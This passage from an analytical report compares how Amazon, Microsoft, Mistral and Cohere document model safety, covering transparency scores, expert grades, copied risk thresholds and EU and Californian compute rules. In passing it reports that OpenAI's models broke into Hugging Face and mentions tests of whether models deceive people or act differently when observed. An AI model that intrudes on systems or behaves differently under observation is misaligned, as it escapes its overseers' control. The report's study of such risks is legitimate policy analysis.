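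If Amazon had listed only the first three risks, two would have been a majority and it would have earned the point. A company can therefore score better on this question by listing fewer risks, although Amazon earned a separate point for its list.

Amazon's answer includes a figure missing from its launch report. According to the service card, Nova models respond safely, on average, to over 90% of 2,400 harmful prompts that Amazon wrote or collected itself. This is hard to reconcile with the Nemesys study, in which Premier answered dangerous biology questions. Both results could be right, because a request about self-harm or animal abuse is easier to recognise than a dangerous question in specialist biology. Amazon's answer gives four benchmark scores for weapons-related knowledge but leaves out the Nemesys result, which the scoring rule didn't require.

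Amazon also lost a point on outside testing. It named six organisations, including Deloitte, Nemesys and METR, and disclosed that it pays for outside evaluations, but not the terms, such as whether Amazon could stop a tester from publishing. The terms matter because they help readers judge how much a tester's silence means. Amazon earned a point for nearly the same list of names on the next question, about which parties it had hired to evaluate risks.

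Amazon also disclosed new information during the process. It first answered "No disclosure" on how it had released Premier. It then added that customers and its own staff had used a private test version for four to five weeks, and that it had evaluated the model again before general release. These details earned it the point. Companies gained almost ten points on average at this stage, so the index partly serves to make companies write documentation they otherwise wouldn't have.

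Mistral won three of its 18 points because its terms of service forbid customers to perform "any vulnerability, penetration, or similar testing" on its products. The three questions are about a reward scheme for people who find flaws, a process for reporting flaws, and legal protection for researchers who look for them. A company can win each point by saying clearly that it has no such thing, and Stanford CRFM reasoned that a ban on testing makes this clear.

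Mistral's only points for monitoring after release came from disclosing that it forbids safety research, and they put it level with Google. This scoring is defensible because the researchers are measuring transparency, and disclosing a ban is more transparent than leaving the policy unstated. But anyone who reads the total as a safety score will give Mistral credit for the ban itself.

Companies seem to be disclosing more about how they protect their models from theft. An earlier study looked at 16 companies that had made voluntary commitments to the White House, including Amazon, Microsoft and Cohere but not Mistral. Wan and colleagues report that, by the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they secured model weights. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies had disclosed this information, including Amazon and Mistral. Such disclosure matters for closed models like Medium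 3 and Nova Premier, but not for Ergo and Large 4, whose weights anyone can download.

### Mistral's failing grade

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, placed Mistral last of nine companies in July 2026. It collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas and sent it to seven experts, who gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew. Mistral got an F in five areas and a D- in the sixth, information sharing.

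Much of this agrees with Mistral's own documents. Mistral had no framework, and the experts found little or nothing to assess in its risk evaluations. It also did poorly on outside safety benchmarks and didn't answer the institute's survey. The report says that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the most severe risks and at times dismiss them.

However, the grade covers a lot besides documentation, such as military work and whistleblower protection. Some of the indicators reflect the institute's own agenda. Of the ten indicators on information sharing, one is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed a statement the institute organised in October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A company could refuse to sign the statement and still document its models well.

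The experts also had no fixed weights for the indicators within each area, so two of them could reasonably grade the same evidence differently. The institute publishes only the averages. This probably makes little difference to the ranking of a company as far behind as Mistral.

The evidence the experts reviewed ends four months before Mistral released Large 4. They would now have that model's cyber scores and refusal rate to assess, but they would still find no framework.

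The institute doesn't rate Amazon, Microsoft or Cohere. It chose companies mainly by how their models ranked on a public leaderboard, but it also wanted at least one from each of North America, Europe and Asia. Mistral, which received an F, may therefore have been included because it is European. We can't conclude that the other three would have done better, although Amazon and Microsoft at least have frameworks that the experts could grade.

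Leaving Amazon out also affects one of the report's main criticisms, that none of the nine companies ran an uplift study on the flagship model the report assessed. Amazon had reported a large uplift study in January. It was the kind of study the experts wanted, though it might not have counted because it tested Nova 2.0 Lite, which is not Amazon's most capable model.

### What a good score leaves open

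A company can do very well on one of these measures and badly on another. IBM discloses a great deal about its data and computing, and its 95 is the highest score in the history of the Transparency Index, but it has no safety framework that METR recognises. xAI discloses very little about its data and computing and tied for last place with 14 points, yet its safety framework, a written policy on severe risks, has six of METR's nine elements.

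Among the four companies, Microsoft has the widest gap between policy and practice. Its framework has everything METR looks for, but risk ratings for its MAI models are missing. METR's count doesn't reflect this because it covers only what policies contain.

None of the scoring systems directly tests whether a company's safety conclusion follows from its evidence. Cohere's paper on Command A gave a figure for every risk it listed, so it would probably satisfy the Transparency Index's question about measuring risks, even though the paper contains incorrect averages. A scorer checking Amazon's evaluation of Nova 2.0 Lite only for thresholds, test results and outside testers could find all three without noticing that the evaluation's conclusion conflicts with its finding on radiological weapons.

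The experts on the Future of Life Institute's panel can consider companies' reasoning, and some of their comments criticise it. But they condense their assessments into one grade per area, and the institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. The Transparency Index includes a point for publishing the code and prompts that outsiders would need to rerun a company's risk tests. This would let them check the results, though not the conclusions, but only IBM received the point.

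METR's review of Nova Premier came closer to providing what is missing, because METR checked the model's work itself and considered other explanations for the results. But the review required skilled people and Amazon's cooperation, and it covered only one of Amazon's three domains.

A simpler review would need only public documents. A reviewer could take each claim that a model is safe, find the test behind it, and ask whether a dangerous model could have got the same result. A dangerous model could have matched Premier's result in the biological weapons study, because the study had no comparison group. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* proposes a similar review for the leading labs, but nobody seems to have published one of these four companies.

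## Did they copy the template, follow the law or answer their customers?

All three explanations are partly right, but for different companies. Amazon and Microsoft borrowed from the leading labs, most clearly in their safety frameworks. Mistral and Cohere mostly publish what their customers are likely to ask about. The law explains less than one might expect, because under European rules most of the required information goes to regulators, and California's rules apply only to models trained with more computing power than any of the four companies has disclosed using.

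Three other explanations are worth checking, and each predicts something different. Weaker models may need less testing, testing may cost too much, or developers may write less about models they give away.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Imitation | Documents share unusual details with those of the leading labs |
| Law | Documents contain what the law makes public, and change when the law does |
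| Capability | The more capable a model is, the more its developer tests and publishes |
| Customers | Documents cover what matters to a buyer and little else |
| Cost | Cheap tests appear everywhere, expensive ones only at rich companies |
| Open weights | A developer publishes less about models it gives away than about those it rents out |

### Signs of borrowing

Amazon's list of risks is weak evidence that it copied the template. According to METR, Amazon's framework and Anthropic's policy at the time covered the same three domains: weapons, cyber operations and automated AI research. But most people asked to name the worst things an AI model might do would mention weapons and hacking, and governments had already done so. The voluntary commitments that Amazon, Microsoft and Cohere made to the White House in 2023 mention biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities,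 and models that copy themselves.

Microsoft's scale for weapons risk is much better evidence of copying. In December 2023 OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which rated models low, medium, high or critical and allowed the release only of models rated medium or below after safeguards. Fourteen months later Microsoft published a framework with the same four levels and the same rule, and its definitions match OpenAI's almost one for one.

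| Level | OpenAI, December 2023 | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Low | About as useful as existing resources | No answer, or only public information |
| Medium | Helps existing experts create known threats | Some help for an existing expert with a known threat |
| High | Lets an expert develop a novel threat, or someone with basic training create a known one | Meaningful help for an expert with a novel threat, or for someone with a science education with a known one |
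| Critical | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or anyone create a known one | Meaningful help for an expert with a highly dangerous novel threat, or far lower barriers for an unskilled person with a known one |

Two companies working separately would be very unlikely to write the same pairs of conditions in the same order. Microsoft also relied on OpenAI's safety documents for years, so it must have known the text well. OpenAI dropped the two lower levels in April 2025, but Microsoft still uses all four.

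Microsoft may not have taken the scale directly from OpenAI, though. METR published the first edition of its comparison of safety frameworks in August 2024, six months before the Paris deadline. A company in a hurry could have found both a structure and sample wording there. But that edition covered only the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so a company that copied from it was still copying the leading labs indirectly.

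METR has since written a whole framework for companies to copy, the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). It is in the public domain, has gaps for a company to fill in, and marks which passages come from European rules and which from Californian law. It came out too late to have influenced the frameworks of February 2025, but it will make future similarities harder to interpret, since two companies could publish the same paragraph without having read each other's policies.

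The frameworks also differ by membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which developers share safety practices. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon joined in May 2024. Microsoft and Amazon wrote frameworks with thresholds for dangerous capabilities, while Cohere and Mistral, which were not members when the frameworks were due, did not. With only four companies this could easily be a coincidence, and companies that already worried about such risks were presumably more likely to join.

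Amazon's evaluations of its Nova models show a different kind of borrowing. Its use of WMDP, ProtocolQA and Cybench is weak evidence of this, because independent researchers created those benchmarks for anyone to use. Deloitte's work on both Claude Opus 4 and Nova Premier is stronger evidence. Amazon's label "system-card-style" leaves little doubt that it was following the system card format.

Amazon and Microsoft seem to have copied the template roughly as it stood in 2024. The leading labs now routinely test whether a model deceives people or behaves differently when observed, but none of the four companies has published a full set of such tests.

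Cohere is the clearest counterexample. It knew the template well enough to criticise the research behind it, but wrote about discrimination and insecure code instead. METR notes that Nvidia's framework also emphasises risks specific to particular uses. Mistral uses some of the leading labs' cyber benchmarks, but mostly to show how good its model is.

### What European law makes public

The EU's AI Act sets two levels of duties for developers of general-purpose models. Every developer must keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", the developer must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

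These duties took effect on 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market by then, such as Nova Premier, Command A and Phi-4, have until August 2027 to comply.

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) is a voluntary code that shows companies how to comply with the law. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. All four companies signed the whole code, as did Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Kroet (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign any of it and said the code restricted innovation. Signatures therefore don't distinguish the four companies from the leading labs. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, so a company without such a model can sign it and have no obligations under it.

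The transparency chapter applies much more widely and comes with a form. The European Commission marks each field to show who may see the answer.

| Information | The EU's AI Office | National authorities | Businesses building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy, or a statement that there isn't one | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the developer cleaned and processed its data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
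| How the developer obtained its data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amount of training data | To two significant figures | To one significant figure | No |
| Computation used in training | To two significant figures | Order of magnitude only | No |
| Results of safety tests | Not on the form | Not on the form | Not on the form |

Regulators see their columns of the form only if the AI Office asks for them, and it has to give a legal basis for each request. Regulators must keep the answers confidential. Businesses can ask for more information if they need it to understand a model's capabilities and limits, and should normally get it within 14 days. The public has no right to the form, and publishing any of it is optional.

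The last row of the table matters most for comparing these companies with the leading labs. A developer could answer every question on the form, publish its data summary and comply fully with the ordinary rules without telling anyone how often its model refuses harmful requests or whether the model can explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous.

The rules for systemic risk require something much closer to a system card. In METR's example framework, which draws mainly on the code's safety chapter, the developer assesses four risks: cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It reports on its assessment before putting the model on the market, and it gives outside evaluators a version with minimal safeguards. But the public gets only summaries, and only "as necessary". Classifying a model as a systemic risk therefore has a big effect on what its developer has to do,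 but a smaller one on what the public can read.

### The 10^25 line

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, each a single addition or multiplication.

The rule of thumb for estimating the total, written as a formula, is:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six in the rule is roughly the number of operations training takes per parameter for each token. When a model reads a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations. The rule counts only active parameters because many large models use only a small share of their parameters for each token.

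Training Mistral Large 3, which has 41 billion active parameters, takes 6 × 41 billion, or 246 billion, operations per token, so it would reach the 10^25 threshold after about 41 trillion tokens. Large 4, with 49 billion active parameters, would reach it after about 34 trillion. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral Large 4*, gives a total of 52 billion when the parameters that convert text into numbers and back are included, which lowers the figure to about 32 trillion tokens.

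| Model | Active parameters | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 | Published token count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 119 trillion | 9.8 trillion |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 34.7 billion | 48 trillion | 33.55 trillion |
| Mistral Large 3 | 41 billion | 41 trillion | None found |
| Mistral Large 4 | 49 billion | 34 trillion | None found |
| Command A | 111 billion | 15 trillion | None found |

Phi-4 is far below the training-compute threshold. Command A would reach it with the least training text because it uses all of its parameters for every token. Yet Command A is far less capable than Large 4, so training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

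If Mistral trained Large 4 on as much text as Microsoft used for MAI-Thinking-1, the total would be 9.9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25. But this estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, which Mistral ran for at least three weeks. The EU counts cumulative training compute, so Large 4 could easily have exceeded the threshold.

The estimate from Mistral's hardware, about 2 × 10^25 operations, is twice the limit, but it assumes that the processors ran at 40% of their peak speed. At 20%, the total would be almost exactly at the limit. The higher estimate implies about 68 trillion tokens, roughly double Microsoft's figure, which is a reason to suspect that the estimate is too high. Franzen reports that Mistral used 3,000 Nvidia H200 processors for Large 3. At 40% of their peak speed, they would need a little over three months to reach the limit, but Mistral doesn't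 seem to have said how long training took.

### How Mistral classifies its models

On its legal portal, Mistral classifies Large 3 as a "General Purpose AI Model", with no mention of systemic risk. It gives the Medium 3 family the same label, but doesn't seem to have published a classification for Large 4.

The label on Large 3 may mean that Mistral used fewer than 10^25 operations. It could also mean that Mistral used more and persuaded the Commission that the model was safe enough. The law firm Quinn Emanuel explains that a developer can present evidence that its model lacks "high-impact capabilities", or that it has them but still poses no systemic risk. Or Mistral may have made a mistake. Outsiders can't tell which, because the token count they would need is on the confidential part of the EU's form.

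Mistral must know roughly how much computing power it used to train each model. According to Steptoe, another law firm, developers have to estimate the total before they begin a large training run and may have to notify the Commission before the run ends. Mistral could end the uncertainty by publishing the total for each model. That would reveal a little about its methods to competitors, but Microsoft has already disclosed its flagship's total.

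Open-source models are exempt from the form unless they pose systemic risk. Large 4 probably doesn't qualify. Cornelißen explains that any company whose business is hosting models for others needs a separate licence from Mistral for commercial use, and the EU's form lists licences with such restrictions separately from free and open-source ones. Mistral therefore probably has to keep a completed form for Large 4 whether or not the model poses systemic risk.

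### Who checks?

The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the European market and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff a few days before these powers took effect.

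The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents some of the providers.

Regulators may also receive less confidential information than the rules suggest. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the European Parliament member Brando Benifei complained that the EU had heard about it from a company blog post. If even the regulator relies on what companies choose to publish, a confidential form is a poor substitute for a public document.

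### California asks for more, from fewer companies

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, comes much closer to requiring a public system card. It covers "frontier models", which take more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the European figure. The strictest requirements apply to developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million. They must write a safety framework, follow it, and, according to the text METR reproduces, "clearly and conspicuously publish" it on their websites. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can leave out trade secrets. Fines go up to $1 million per violation.

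Amazon and Microsoft have more than enough revenue. But even the higher estimate for Large 4 is a fifth of the Californian threshold, and MAI-Thinking-1 was probably well below it too. Amazon hasn't published enough about its Nova models for a similar estimate. So the law that would do most to make these companies write system cards may not yet apply to any of their models.

### How well does the law fit?

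The law can't explain the first frameworks, because Amazon, Microsoft and Cohere published theirs in February 2025, six months before the European duties began and almost eleven before SB 53 took effect. Amazon's launch report on Nova Premier and Cohere's safety chapter on Command A also came before those dates. The companies may have been partly preparing for the law, since the EU had already passed the AI Act and experts were drafting the code. But Amazon and Cohere linked their frameworks to the Seoul commitments, and the Paris summit deadline explains the timing better.

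The law better explains what happened later. In February 2026 Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation to its framework, the two of the code's four main risks that it had lacked. Google's framework already covered similar risks, so Microsoft could have been copying again. But Microsoft also began using European, Californian and New York law to decide which models to screen, and copying doesn't explain that well. It hasn't set any levels for the two new risks, which suggests it added them because they were on a list. The code calls for measurable levels for each systemic risk, so Microsoft would seem to fall short of it for any model above the line.

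Cohere's Command A+ fits the legal explanation even better. Cohere released it under the Apache 2.0 licence. That should exempt the model from the form, if it is below the threshold, but not from the public data summary. Cohere published the summary but no safety results. Microsoft's best-documented MAI models also tend to be those on sale in Europe.

The law explains Amazon's documentation less well. Its framework still has no domain for loss of control or manipulation, so it hasn't followed the code as Microsoft has, at least in public. The ordinary European rules didn't require Amazon to publish the two Nova evaluations, though it may have had to publish a summary if Nova 2 Lite counts as a systemic risk. Mistral offers a documentation file for Large 3, but it didn't have to produce one if the model, which has an Apache licence, is below the systemic-risk threshold.

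### Do weaker models need less testing?

Capability explains why Microsoft left its smallest Phi models alone, but it explains little else about how much these companies test. Amazon's Nova Premier solved one of Cybench's 40 hacking puzzles without guidance and Mistral's Large 4 solved 37, yet Amazon published a study of biological weapons risk and Mistral didn't. Cohere published less about Command A+ than about the weaker Command A.

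Cornelißen reports that Mistral's Large 4 scored 26 points on a general index where the best closed models scored 58 and 59. That gap might be a good reason for Mistral not to test like the leading developers, even if it isn't the actual reason.

The answer depends on what the test is for. A model that can explain how to grow a dangerous virus can still do so after a competitor releases something better. Even a model far behind today's best can be well ahead of those that worried governments in 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the best models in the world when the companies met in Seoul, scored about 54% on the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, a light model from a company that trails the leaders, scored 79.6% in December 2025.

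A new model that trails the leading ones tends to add less to what attackers already have, and the European code allows for this to some extent. In METR's example framework, a developer can skip outside evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already had a full assessment. But the developer has to show that the models are similar, which for biology means running some biology tests.

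The excuse that a model is too weak to be dangerous largely no longer applies to trillion-parameter open models such as Large 4 and Ergo. Mistral's own scores rule it out for hacking. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether it holds for biology, but Nova 2 Lite already scores higher than expert virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments, and it would be surprising if every larger model did worse.

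### What business customers ask for

A hospital that wants to use an AI model will probably ask first where its patients' data goes. The German consultancy Gosign offers to check whether organisations can lawfully use Mistral Large for information covered by professional secrecy. It examines each way of buying the model, such as through Microsoft's or Google's cloud, and describes its subject as "the contract chain, not the model". In Built In's *Mistral AI*, Erika Bahr, who runs an AI company, says banks and hospitals have reason to like open models because they can run them locally and see where the data goes.

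Mistral answers these customer questions very thoroughly. In its preview post for Large 4, it promises a European service that it runs "independently of other digital service providers and under European law". The explanation that companies are answering their customers also fits Cohere's and Microsoft's careful measurements of needless refusals, and a Microsoft model card that begins with how to pay for the model.

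This explanation fits Mistral and Cohere well, but there is little direct evidence about buyers. A consultancy and a software founder don't speak for every bank. Customers may also ask for safety results in private, and the European code gives them a way to do so. If large buyers are getting test results under confidentiality agreements, the companies have done more testing than their public documents show.

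Customer demand can't explain Amazon's evaluation of Premier, because no sales team would want to advertise how many dangerous biology questions a model had answered. Selling to businesses also doesn't prevent a company from writing system cards, since Anthropic and OpenAI publish them and have many business customers.

### What testing costs

Safety tests vary widely in price. WMDP, for example, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions. If each question takes 200 tokens and the model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, the whole test would cost about $16 at the public prices Cornelißen gives for Large 4 ($0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens).

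An uplift study is much more expensive. Nemesys recruited nearly 800 people for Amazon's study of Nova 2 Lite. If each worked for a day and received $200, their pay would total about $160,000, not counting any experts paid to design the tasks and grade the plans. Training Large 4 took about 5.5 million processor-hours, which would cost over $16 million at an assumed $3 an hour. At these invented rates, paying the participants would add about 1% to the cost of training, and WMDP would add about a millionth.

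Qualified people are probably harder to find than money. Few virologists can judge whether an answer would help someone make a weapon, and companies and governments compete for them. METR's staff graded Premier's research work by hand, which would be hard to do for dozens of models a year. A company the size of Cohere could reasonably say it can't do this kind of testing for every release.

Cost is a fair explanation for the missing uplift studies but a poor one for the missing $16 tests. It also doesn't explain why Microsoft, which could afford both, put dangerous-capability tests out of scope for its flagship model. Cohere, with far less money, wrote a more detailed safety chapter for Command A than Amazon did for any Nova model at launch.

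### Do developers write less about open models?

Amazon fits this explanation best, though the evidence is still early. It has published two long evaluations of closed Nova models and none yet for Ergo, which came out only on 1 December. Microsoft fits less well. It skipped dangerous-capability tests for Phi, which has open weights, but also for the closed MAI-Thinking-1. Cohere released the weights of both Command A and Command A+, but documented one far better than the other.

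Open weights may affect documentation more indirectly than directly. They attract customers who want control, and those customers' questions shape the documents. Releasing open weights can also exempt a developer from some of the EU's documentation requirements, which is strange for safety because an open release can't be undone. The EU removes the exemption for models with systemic risk, so it depends heavily on a threshold of 10^25 training operations that can't be checked.

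### Do good examples spread?

An optimist could argue that the leading labs' example has spread much further than any law required. Before 2023 there were no system cards for large language models. By early 2025, two of the four companies had frameworks with thresholds for weapons and hacking, and Microsoft's levels came almost directly from OpenAI. The best evidence for this view is Amazon's report that Nova 2 Lite gave people meaningful help with plans for radiological weapons. Amazon could have left this out, and outsiders probably would not have known. Even Mistral, which had published no safety results for Large 3, published a refusal rate and cyber scores for Large 4 ten months later.

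On this view, the gaps are mostly delays. Companies first copy the general structure, then learn to run the tests, and eventually publish the results on time. The leading labs also took several years to do this.

A pessimist would say that companies making voluntary promises end up publishing as little as they can without anyone important complaining. Mistral is the best evidence for this. It has apparently never published the framework it promised, and it got an F from the Future of Life Institute, but it doesn't seem to have lost business over either. Other companies can see this. Cohere's safety reporting got shorter as its models improved, and Microsoft promised risk ratings but hasn't published them for the MAI models. The leading labs have sometimes set a bad example too. OpenAI, for instance, released GPT-4.1 without a safety report.

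The pessimist can also explain why frameworks spread further than system cards. A company writes a framework once, can borrow most of it, and reveals nothing embarrassing, while a system card takes new work for every model and may contain bad news. If companies were copying because they shared the leading labs' concerns, we would expect them to copy the tests at least as eagerly as the policies. Amazon eventually copied the tests, but Microsoft has done so only for its cyber models, if at all.

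The pessimist has trouble explaining why Amazon published bad news that it could have hidden, and the optimist has trouble explaining why Cohere, which already knew how to write a good safety chapter, stopped doing so with Command A+.

Mistral may soon provide another test. Cornelißen writes that it has promised a detailed technical report on Large 4, and its customers can already download the model. A report that covered only architecture and coding scores would support the pessimist. If Mistral included biology results and said what score would have stopped the release, the optimist would have a much better case.
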